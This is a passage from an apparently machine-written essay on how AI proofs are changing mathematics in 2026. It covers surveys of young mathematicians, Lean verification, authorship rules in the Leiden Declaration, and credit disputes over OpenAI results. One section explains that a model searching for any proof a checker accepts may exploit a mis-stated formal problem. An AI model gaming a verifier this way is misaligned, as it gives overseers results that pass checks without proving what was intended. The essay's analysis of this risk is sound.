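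Some of the survey's respondents don't feel the loss. One had enjoyed pushing the frontier forward but cared more about learning the answers: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it inconsistent to believe that mathematics is beautiful in itself and then quit because a machine does it better. This is a good reply to people who say that AI has ruined mathematics, but a weaker one to the anonymous student, who never denied that the results would be beautiful and only wanted to discover some of them.

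### From solving problems to choosing and explaining them

Mathematicians most often predict that their job will change. In June, Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post that mathematicians have to decide which questions are interesting, rather than simply pull conjectures out of a box. She compared them to a geologist, who could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth but has better things to do. Rodrigo Ochigame, who questioned OpenAI's secrecy in May, thought the job might evolve but wouldn't vanish, and expected more emphasis on setting directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas matter.

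Some mathematicians already work with AI and like it. Abhishek Saha spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks, and felt like the conductor instead of the whole orchestra. Matt Baker used AI to prove and formalize new theorems and to write software. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), he called AI "a fantastic tool" for him personally at this stage in his career, but he also wanted mathematicians to protect what needs protecting before it is too late.

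The qualification about his career matters, but age alone doesn't explain the divide. Several of the survey's respondents were also pleased, because they got stuck less often, could find a lemma in a textbook of thousands of pages, and could run several projects at once. One expected AI to end the pressure to publish constantly, which had produced many bad papers before AI existed. Another got more done than ever but was much more pessimistic about the future, expecting AI to take over the big-picture work as well within about a year. Windows on Theory's August essay *Math after AI* (2026) expressed both excitement and grief at the change.

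The new role faces two serious objections. The first is that nobody may want to pay for it. Tao's picture of the future, which the anonymous student calls Math 2.0, has more room for exposition, understanding and organizing a huge body of machine-made results. One respondent suspected that people with permanent posts were mostly leading this conversation, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale. Tasmin Chu, in *Mathematicians need to act*, wrote that some mathematicians she had talked to expected to become something like artists, but few artists can live off their art.

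The second objection is about training. Choosing a promising direction takes judgement, and the anonymous student argues that today's experts acquired theirs through years of failed attempts. If AI does the technical work from the start, students may never learn to direct it. The student thinks that preserving some independent problem-solving in graduate school would not be enough. One survey respondent said that each time they had AI explain a difficult argument, working through the next one alone became harder.

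Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut had himself warned, two days after the October release, that mathematics was "about to lose an entire generation". He also thought it would be paradoxical for people to avoid a field during a scientific revolution, a remark the anonymous student seems to have had in mind. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), he accepted the student's concerns but argued that people who think the field is heading for disaster should stay and help change its direction, and that those with secure posts have a duty to protect those without them.

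David Madore, who teaches at Télécom Paris, was more guarded in *Letter to a worried student* (Madore, 2026), a private email that he later published. He admitted that mathematicians, himself included, were extremely concerned and that he could promise nothing. His main reason for hope was that understanding is a human activity, so solving problems serves no purpose unless some people understand the solutions. That is a good reason for society to want mathematicians, but a student can't tell from it how many society will employ.

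### What the survey can and cannot show

The MIT survey is the best evidence so far on how widespread these worries are among young mathematicians. 69.9% of those who answered said that they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives more of the results:

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
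|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so. The 8% fits the wording of the main question, because somebody whose chance of staying falls from 90% to 80% counts towards the 69.9% but will probably stay.

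Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous. It spread through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents worked in the United States, and about 85% were graduate students. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, so a later survey might well have found more worry.

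The survey can't show that the unit distance proof from May drove anyone out of mathematics. Its main question covered only the previous couple of months, so the answers describe how people's plans changed from about July onwards, when the proof was already known. By the time they answered, respondents had also heard about the Jacobian counterexample, the ten August results and, in September, an announced solution to a famous problem about fluids.

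It also does not count lost jobs. None of the mathematicians who predict fewer posts, students or grants supports the prediction with figures on hiring, admissions or funding. It was also too early for hiring figures, because the first full hiring season since the summer's results was only starting in the autumn. So there is good evidence that many young mathematicians are worried and reconsidering their plans, but none yet that AI has reduced the number of jobs.

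### Paid to teach

Universities pay most of their mathematicians to teach as well as to do research, and an AI proof of a conjecture doesn't reduce the number of engineering students who need calculus. So a sudden loss of permanent posts is less likely than the speed of AI's progress might suggest. Postdocs hired mainly for research have less protection. Professors could also keep their jobs but lose much of their research time if universities decided that machines could do the research.

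Some survey respondents saw an opportunity. One thought that specializing in teaching might offer better job security, since people seemed to be moving from solving to explaining. Another hoped that universities would start hiring for the ability to explain difficult ideas clearly, which would improve teaching.

But teaching protects jobs only as long as students enroll and want people to teach them. One respondent had noticed professors sending students to AI when the students asked for a human mentor. Another no longer knew what to tell a high-school student considering a mathematics degree, except that no other degree seemed safer from AI.

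## Can mathematicians trust and understand proofs found by AI?

In July, Oslobođenje reported that Thomas Chen had warned against relying on AI systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands, because this affects the basis of what mathematics ought to be as a human activity. A month earlier, a Leiden University news article about the Leiden Declaration had opened with much the same question about what happens when a proof is the work of "an algorithm that no one fully understands".

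Chen may be objecting that people can't see how a model arrives at its answer. He may mean that the answer could be wrong, and he did say that on harder problems AI's answers still need human analysis and intuition. Or he may be thinking of a proof that is correct but that no person can follow, which would explain why he brought up mathematics as a human activity. Someone could hold one of these views and reject the others.

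Only the complaint about the hidden search applies to the unit distance proof, which was the subject of the article. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but the proof itself was an ordinary mathematical text that outside mathematicians read, checked and shortened.

### A hidden search

Mathematicians have long accepted proofs without knowing how they were found. A journal article normally leaves out the failed attempts, and referees judge the finished argument. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Nobody could fully explain how he found them, but others later proved most of them, and their origin was then no reason to doubt them. The Jacobian counterexample is an even clearer case, because anyone with algebra software can confirm it without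 knowing how the model found it.

So the hidden search gives people little reason to distrust a proof they have checked, though more reason to feel that something is missing. Failed attempts show where a problem is difficult, and a person who solves a problem can usually tell colleagues what didn't work. Even the abridged reasoning from May helped in this way because it showed some of the ideas that the model had dropped.

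The October release offered much less. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. They thought OpenAI was wrong to call these summaries "reasoning traces". Readers of the other papers have only the finished argument.

### Computer proofs before AI

Oslobođenje contrasted AI with older computer proofs, in which researchers could follow the algorithm and check every step. The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must have different ones. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by imagining the smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Working largely by hand, they showed that such a map must contain at least one of well over a thousand small arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, their program then showed that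 one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and turn this into a four-colouring of the original, so the imagined map can't exist.

Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program was for, and other people could inspect it, but checking the proof was still miserable work. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check it, soon gave up and devised a simpler proof, which used 633 arrangements and also needed a computer. In 2005, almost 30 years after the theorem was first proved, Georges Gonthier finished checking a full proof in Coq, a program much like Lean.

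By this standard, the unit distance proof is more open. People came up with the idea for the 1976 proof, but a machine had to work through cases that no person could have done by hand. Although the idea for the May 2026 proof came from a machine, people could check everything else themselves. This supports Chen if he is concerned with who does the thinking, but not if he is concerned with whether anyone can check the result.

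Mathematicians can also be dissatisfied with a correct proof that didn't involve AI. Many disliked the four-colour proof because it established that four colours are enough without giving a reason that a person could understand.

### Errors in the October papers

Noga Alon warned in Oslobođenje that AI models sometimes produce nonsense. His warning applies much better to OpenAI's October release, which contained 722 papers on 372 problems, than to the unit distance proof, which he had read and admired. The October release has far too many papers for a group like the nine mathematicians of May to read.

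By 10 October, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs. Together these make up less than 5% of the 372 problems, and they consider repairs normal in research at this level. The press was more concerned, and on 9 October *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Cracks appear in OpenAI's wall of proofs".

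The count of seventeen is probably too low, because four days is not long enough to find most of the mistakes in 722 papers, one of which has 199 pages. In a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) called the release a watershed and praised its "tremendous ideas", but he also called the papers "atrociously written" and said some were wrong. Bad writing makes mistakes harder to find, because a reader has to work out what a passage means before judging whether it is true.

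The papers also depend on each other. One of the biggest results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. If, for example, each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

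### What a Lean check covers

Lean can remove this kind of doubt, and 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. Readers had to check the rest the usual way, by reading through the arguments.

A proof in Lean consists of a statement and the steps that lead to it. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of who or what wrote it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's basic axioms and any further assumptions the author has declared, which Lean can list. So a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long, and read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions.

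The reader can't skip those parts, because the kernel can't check them against what people meant. Lean's conventions sometimes differ from ordinary ones. For the whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the usual answer is not one of those numbers. It also defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Lean's standard definition of distance created a similar risk in the unit distance problem. Contradictory conditions are a worse problem, because if a theorem is about objects that can't exist, the kernel will accept any conclusion about them.

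Such mistakes are more dangerous when an AI model writes both the statement and the proof. A wrongly stated problem is often easier than the real one, so a model searching for any proof the kernel will accept may well find one that relies on the mistake. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

How much this matters depends on the problem. The release's theorem on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has a formal statement of only nine lines, which uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Leech and colleagues thought this left little room for rigging, and they pointed to a separate replication of the check. A problem about objects that Mathlib lacks needs new definitions, and any of them could be slightly wrong. But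 comparing a few definitions with a textbook is far less work than refereeing a long paper.

The Leiden Declaration had warned about this gap, saying that even formalized arguments can mislead because of the translation between computer code and human concepts. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of 26 July, Gowers thought this had become less of a problem since the September 2025 workshop where the declaration began, because the best models made things up much less often and translation into Lean kept improving. He had just used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to put a complicated paper into Lean without needing to know any Lean. But someone who can't read Lean has to rely on others to check that the resulting statement is the one they meant.

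### Gowers's fear

In the same post, Gowers worried much more about whether people would still understand mathematics. The Leiden Declaration describes proofs as giving both certainty and an understanding of why a result is true, but checking a proof in Lean gives only certainty. Gowers had taken part in the Leiden workshop and was glad the declaration existed, but he didn't sign it because it sounded more confident than he felt.

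In the same post, he described losing two problems to GPT 5.6 Pro after thinking hard about them. He had worked on both with much younger collaborators, who gave them to the model with his approval. He had mixed feelings about this, as he had many times when another mathematician solved a problem he was fond of. He was more plainly sad about losing part of his own research programme. He had put a lot of thought into a more traditional kind of automatic theorem proving, hoping to extend the range of problems that computers can solve, but wrote that "that ship has sailed now".

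Gowers then imagined an AI system that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there, translates its proofs into Lean and explains them in as much detail as anyone wants. He asked whether mathematicians should resist such a future. An obvious reason to resist is that they would lose the pleasure of struggling with a problem for months or years. After forty years of doing this, Gowers would miss it too, but he distrusted the argument because it would mean holding back mathematics so that a tiny part of the world's population could enjoy doing it slowly.

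His main worry was the "possible destruction of mathematical culture". Much of what mathematicians know is only in their heads. He imagined a pandemic that killed every mathematician and nobody else. The libraries would be intact, but "nobody would have the faintest idea what to do" with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI might produce a similar result without any deaths if people no longer saw a reason to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature would be much larger, but no community would share an understanding of any part of it. Almost all of mathematics would be like the few areas that survive today only in old papers that nobody reads.

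The comparison with a pandemic goes too far in one respect, because the survivors would have nobody to teach them, whereas the people in Gowers's other story would have a machine that could explain every proof. He saw this himself, and imagined a future "ChatGPT 8.2" that would ask readers about their tastes and background and then write the ideal textbook for each of them. His fear would come true only if people stopped learning the proofs, or learned them only in private, so that mathematics was no longer something they did together. That could happen even if the proofs were comprehensible.

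Gowers suggested changing what mathematicians admire. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem and another works out how to explain the solution to colleagues, he thought most of the credit should go to the second. Future research mathematicians might choose from a vast number of AI-generated results and write books about their selection. But he immediately doubted his proposal, because he saw no reason why AI couldn't eventually do this too. He would have preferred slower progress but knew of no practical way to bring it about.

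Other mathematicians shared this fear. Coda Story spoke to more than a dozen of them for an article in late August and listed the worry that nobody would be left to understand machine-made mathematics, "let alone vouch for" it.

In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because they are so fast that they would already have produced a much bigger flood of results. The October release came eight weeks later, and the literature grew faster than he had seen until then. OpenAI's model failed on more than nine in ten of the problems it tried, so the release doesn't show that models had overtaken people at everything, but a flood of results is enough to make understanding them a problem.

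### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved in November, is a much harder test of understanding than the unit distance conjecture. The zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and the points where it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

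In October OpenAI's 199-page paper proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8, so none lies more than 3/8 from the line. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a sliver at the edge that gets narrower and narrower. The new bound means that the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). Under the full hypothesis, the limit is about x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, below which there are about 1.8 · 10^22 primes, this reduces the possible error from 10^21 to 10^12, ignoring smaller factors.

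Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure, given the October result. The next morning he woke to news of Alpöge's proof, written in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed its checks within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks. It is also easier to tell whether the formal statement matches the intended one here than for most of the October results, because the hypothesis takes only a line or two to state and Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function. So people could be sure of the theorem almost at once, long before anyone could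 have read the proof.

At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 600 days to read the original version, without stopping to think. On 25 November a version with about 76,000 lines appeared, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The same reader would finish it in less than three days. This version is about 230 times shorter than the original and about five times as long as the first Lean version of the unit distance proof.

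The shorter version shows that most of the original length was unnecessary, so the original length was a poor guide to how hard the proof is to understand. But Lean proofs spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, and someone could follow all 76,000 lines of the shorter version without seeing why the argument works. A few good pages of ordinary prose might convey the idea to people who never open the code.

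At least one mathematician presumably knows most of the route to the proof, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

On 26 November, when the proof was six days old, Brumfiel (2026) asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution to a century-old math problem*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, whether anyone will ever understand it. The lack of a readable account after two weeks is weak evidence that there will never be one, because Robertson and his colleagues published their simpler proof of the four-colour theorem 21 years after the original.

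A theorem can also be useful before people understand its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. These results now hold without the assumption, and people can use them without knowing how Claude proved the hypothesis.

People can only adapt a new method to another problem, however, if they know the idea behind it. Aaronson had made this point about the October papers. He had no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people were happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

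Calegari also disagreed that proving enough theorems would finish a subject. Much of number theory is about the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connects number theory to other fields. The October release had barely touched the program's most general problems. Even if it had solved all of them, he wrote, calling number theory solved would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

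### Digesting proofs afterwards

The usual reply to Chen and Gowers is that people can work out what a machine-made proof means once they have it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defended this view in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He was answering a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, which Tao published on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

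Nguyen agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. In his view, it may likewise "take a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that isn't necessarily a flaw.

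Nguyen's employer sells AI, but his example is fair. It is less reassuring than he suggests, though, because the people who classified the simple groups understood their own parts of the proof and could teach them to others. When a machine produces the proof, a community that understands it has to form afterwards.

Mathematicians understood the May proof quickly. Nine of them explained the unit distance proof in a 19-page companion paper, according to The AI Vaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*. About a week later, people used the proof's central idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture, which is good evidence that they understood it, since they had to grasp the idea to apply it to another problem. Mathematicians also found clearer explanations of the July results on graphs and polynomial maps within days. These cases are strong evidence that AI's proofs are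 not, in general, beyond human comprehension.

But all three arguments were short, and each was famous enough to attract experts who would drop other work to check it. In May, Victor Wang suspected that people would be less willing to check a longer proof in detail. If each of the 372 October problems needed nine experts, there would be more than 3,300 assignments, many of them on badly written papers about less famous questions. The Decoder reports that Tao warned in his July lecture that a shortage of proofs could give way to an overload, with results arriving faster than people can review and process them.

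Mathematicians don't have to digest every result. Most published papers have few readers, and Gowers takes this for granted in his idea of selecting the best machine-made results. Tao told the congress that the hard work left for people would be understanding why AI's proofs are correct and explaining this to others. Michael Harris, who is usually far more critical of AI, told Coda Story that the speakers at the talks he attended there had all insisted that people need to make sense of the results. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, by one of the Leiden Declaration's drafters, likewise describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics.

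In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a plan for Dutch mathematics from late November, Brune and van Erven (2026) try to turn this agreement into a principle. They accept that AI may generate arguments and check details, but they want people to remain responsible for understanding a result, judging its value and standing behind its correctness. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone can already stand behind the correctness by vouching for the statement and the check, without having read the proof. Taking responsibility for understanding the proof is a much larger commitment, and it needs people with the time and training to do it.

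AI can also help with this work, as Gowers expected, by shortening proofs and explaining them in plain language. But Lean can't check an explanation written in English. A model could give a convincing but wrong explanation of a correct proof, and only a reader who already knows the subject well would notice.

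## Who gets the credit, and what rules did mathematicians ask for?

In his July article for chip.pl, Kowal asked who a proof's author is when a machine produced it and scientists only verified it. A mathematical paper's author normally has the idea, vouches for the argument, answers colleagues' questions about it and lists the paper when applying for jobs. Nobody did all of this for the unit distance proof, so several parties have some claim to authorship.

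### Five possible authors

The model has the strongest claim to credit for the idea, because it found the counterexample without human guidance. But it can't take responsibility for its work, so blaming it would have been pointless if somebody had found a gap in June. It also has no career that credit could help.

OpenAI's paper lists the company as its author and names no people. The company can answer for mistakes, but readers can't tell from its name who understands the proof, and the credit mostly serves as advertising.

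Lijie Chen, who used the model, has a weaker claim to credit because the prompt only asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. Others have given their models more help. Xiao Ma supplied a small hint when GPT-5.5 repeated the disproof, and Levent Alpöge guided Claude through much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A person's share of the credit might depend on how many bits of hints they provided, to use the terms of Gowers's comment from May.

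The outside mathematicians did more than verify the proof, and they got credit for their additional work by signing their own papers. All nine signed the companion paper, and Will Sawin alone signed the one with the exponent 1.014. The mathematicians left the credit for the original counterexample to the model.

The proof also depends on earlier work by people such as Golod and Shafarevich, who by custom are cited but not listed as authors. Melanie Matchett Wood complained in May that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work, and the companion paper supplied some of this history. Colleagues can ask a human author whether they had read an earlier paper or had the same idea independently, but when a model has been trained on most of the literature, even its makers may be unable to tell.

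OpenAI defended its choice on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company argued that if people signed a proof that came entirely from an AI system, they would give a false picture of what the system had done and of what real intellectual work by humans is. OpenAI credited the model with the ideas, but its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and the company took responsibility for their correctness. This is a fair description of who did what, but it doesn't settle who should understand a proof and explain it to others, as the nine mathematicians did in May.

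### What the Leiden working group asked for

Mathematicians had started drafting rules long before the model solved the problem. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University's Lorentz Center to discuss machines and mathematical research. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened the group, which also included Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, both critics of OpenAI's May announcement. Ochigame told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that he had probably never known so much debate over such a short text. The 11-page declaration appeared on 2 June, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement.

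The working group begins with the values it wants to protect. It says proofs should give certainty and understanding, and results should have named authors who answer for them. Anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty, and choose their own research directions. The group thinks AI threatens all of these values, and that students and early-career mathematicians are most at risk.

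Eleven recommendations are for individual mathematicians. Each paper should have a separate section disclosing the AI models, proof assistants, other software and computing resources they used. Referees who use AI should say how. Authors should make the referees' work easier by giving complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. They should also follow the principles of open science.

The group answers Kowal's question by saying that only the human authors are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations, and that neither credit nor responsibility should go to an automated system. Because AI tools are bad at naming their sources, authors have to make an effort to find the earlier work a result draws on. If they can't attribute it satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.

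The remaining advice to individual mathematicians is to help journalists judge claims in their own subfields, keep up with the new tools and welcome people from other disciplines. Before choosing a tool, mathematicians should consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary one would do, even if it takes longer. They should also think about how others might use their research, for example in warfare or mass surveillance, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

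Professional societies and research funders get eight recommendations:

- Build up expertise, and prepare to step in when somebody claims a major result by unconventional means.
- Lead on rules for publishing and refereeing work done with AI.
- Hold AI results to standards that fit their risks, for example by requiring a human description of the central argument, a formal check or outside review before submission.
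- Draw up sample licences, so that nobody trains a model on a paper without the author's consent.
- Insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role.
- Support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are independent of industry.
- Provide lawyers and codes of practice for researchers who work with companies.
- Consider the declaration's values when funding joint projects with industry.

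The group wants governments to strengthen authors' legal rights, regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it also asks them to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

It asks the least of AI companies and admits that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It calls on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the standards expected of any colleague and to let employees speak openly about company policy. It doesn't directly ask companies to release their models or report failed attempts.

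OpenAI had already met some of these standards in May, thanks to its outside reviewers and their companion paper. But it announced the result on its own website, did not disclose the computing costs and named no human author.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main worldwide organization of mathematicians, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Its vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that human judgement and fair, transparent practices must guide the future of research. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society called the declaration "timely and important" in a notice with the same title. More than 130 people had signed by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The count reached 2,616 on 19 June and passed 3,000 by August, so most people signed in the first two and a half weeks.

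### Unreleased models and chosen problems

The working group also worries about who controls research. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. Portegies gave Sloman an older example from Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems but didn't publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. He blamed commercial interest for such secrecy.

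When a model is unreleased, people outside the company can still check its proof, but they can't repeat the run or find out how often the model fails. Researchers working on the same problem also have no way of knowing that a company may be about to solve it.

OpenAI's disclosure during the summer was uneven. It published its prompts in May and July, but not the model's raw output in May. In August it released the model's own account of its thinking for each of the ten results and put the computing cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog that there was no public information on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the ten successes came from 20 attempts or 2,000.

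The Leiden Declaration gives two reasons why companies are so interested in mathematics. One is advertising, since solving a famous problem makes a good demonstration. The other is that mathematics is useful for training models. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, so a company can generate huge numbers of problems and use the results of the checks to improve a model, without paying people to grade the answers. The companies hope that a model trained this way will also reason better about other subjects.

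The group fears that questions will then attract attention because machines can handle them, regardless of how deep they are. University budgets are under pressure, so departments may find it hard to turn down a company's money. Attention has not obviously shifted in this way yet. The unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the cycle double cover conjecture were all famous decades before any AI company existed, so the companies were using mathematicians' judgement of what mattered. But they took only the precise, self-contained questions, not the long programmes of theory that Daniel Litt described in May.

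### Objections to the declaration

In his Substack post *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman objects that the working group risks putting credit for individuals ahead of progress in the field. He suggests seeing all proven mathematics as a product of humanity, which would make training models on it seem less like taking something from its authors. The group does mention the collective human labour behind AI results, but Bachman doesn't see how any of its recommendations address it.

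Bachman is right that mathematics is a shared resource, because nobody owns a theorem. But readers use citations to find where an earlier author explained an idea in more detail. Hiring committees also use them to judge candidates, so young mathematicians would lose the most if citations disappeared.

OpenAI's August results soon provided two examples. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University found that OpenAI's new bound on packing balls in high-dimensional space depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. The AI-written paper presented the argument as its own. Miller said OpenAI was "running roughshod" over earlier work and that this pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge made a similar point about the two earlier papers behind the result on non-sofic groups. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to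 credit the earlier ideas in the paper, but he blamed the company for claiming in its publicity that there had been no progress for a decade.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported both complaints, though only Miller speaks of misconduct in the article. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. A missing citation doesn't prove anyone meant to hide a source, since a model can reproduce an idea without a record of where it came from. But the company had time to search the literature before publishing, and a human author who didn't would also face criticism.

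The working group wants mathematicians to keep their research open to everyone, but it also wants to stop companies from training on papers without consent. Victor Wang had already raised the question of consent in May. The two demands are difficult to combine. A licence can meet both by allowing everyone to read a paper but not to train a model on it, but it helps only if authors can find out what went into the training data.

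The authorship clause fits a mathematician who uses AI as a tool, but is harder to apply to the unit distance proof. The group would deny credit to the model, and OpenAI refuses to name people who did not have the idea. If both are right, nobody gets credit for the discovery, and whoever publishes the proof is only responsible for it. That would be strange, though perhaps not unfair, in a profession that cares so much about who proved what.

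Some mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, welcomed the declaration without agreeing with the whole text. According to Gizmodo, Christoph Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, wrote in the column announcing its endorsement that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Harris defended the declaration in Columbia News, arguing that optimists and pessimists about AI both fear that companies' claims, which journalists often repeat uncritically, give the public a distorted idea of what mathematics is for.

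### The Navier-Stokes dispute

In September the argument turned from missing citations to unpublished work. On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move, can break down. In rare cases the equations make a fluid's speed infinite at some point, which is impossible in nature. Finding out whether this can happen is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The proof had already passed a check in Lean.

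The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted that he and Alpöge had found such a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Mathematicians widely regard this as a step towards Navier-Stokes. Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July. In a statement on the Monday, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress the previous week and then used their method to solve the full problem.

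According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this at a press briefing on the Tuesday. He said the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. He acknowledged that its Navier-Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but emphatically denied that their work had influenced OpenAI. He said the company had not used their prompt or proofs to prompt its models.

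The two sides agree that the methods are similar. Bubeck also said that the proof dated from the weekend before the announcement. By Buckmaster's account, the news had already reached OpenAI by then. The two sides disagree over whether the news influenced the proof.

The similarity is weak evidence, because neither side invented the method, which is called forcing. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it, and they have a claim to credit whichever side is right. Córdoba said they were "a little bit in shock". A model could have found their method in the literature, just as Buckmaster and Alpöge could. The timing looks more suspicious, but *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an OpenAI statement from 21 September, says that the company began training this model only on 28 August. OpenAI would probably have tried the model on famous problems in early September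 anyway.

OpenAI could also have benefited without seeing any of the pair's work. Somebody who hears that a method has just worked on the Euler equations can ignore most other approaches to Navier-Stokes, which in Gowers's terms amounts to many bits of information. Bubeck's denial of any influence covers this possibility, but his specific point about prompts and proofs does not. Dated prompts and logs of the model's runs could settle much of the dispute.

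Part of the anger was about professional courtesy. Mathematicians normally avoid beating a colleague to the last step, as the open letter about Caltech's Mathathon later put it. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*, OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents on the problem, and no small team of people can win a race against that many. The article reports on a panel in Heidelberg on 15 September, where Harris and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze appeared with Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced in July that he was joining OpenAI.

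### Twenty-five Fields medallists

On 11 September, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration on the "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that it came out of a week of discussions among them. He regretted that they did not have time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had, but they considered the matter too urgent to wait.

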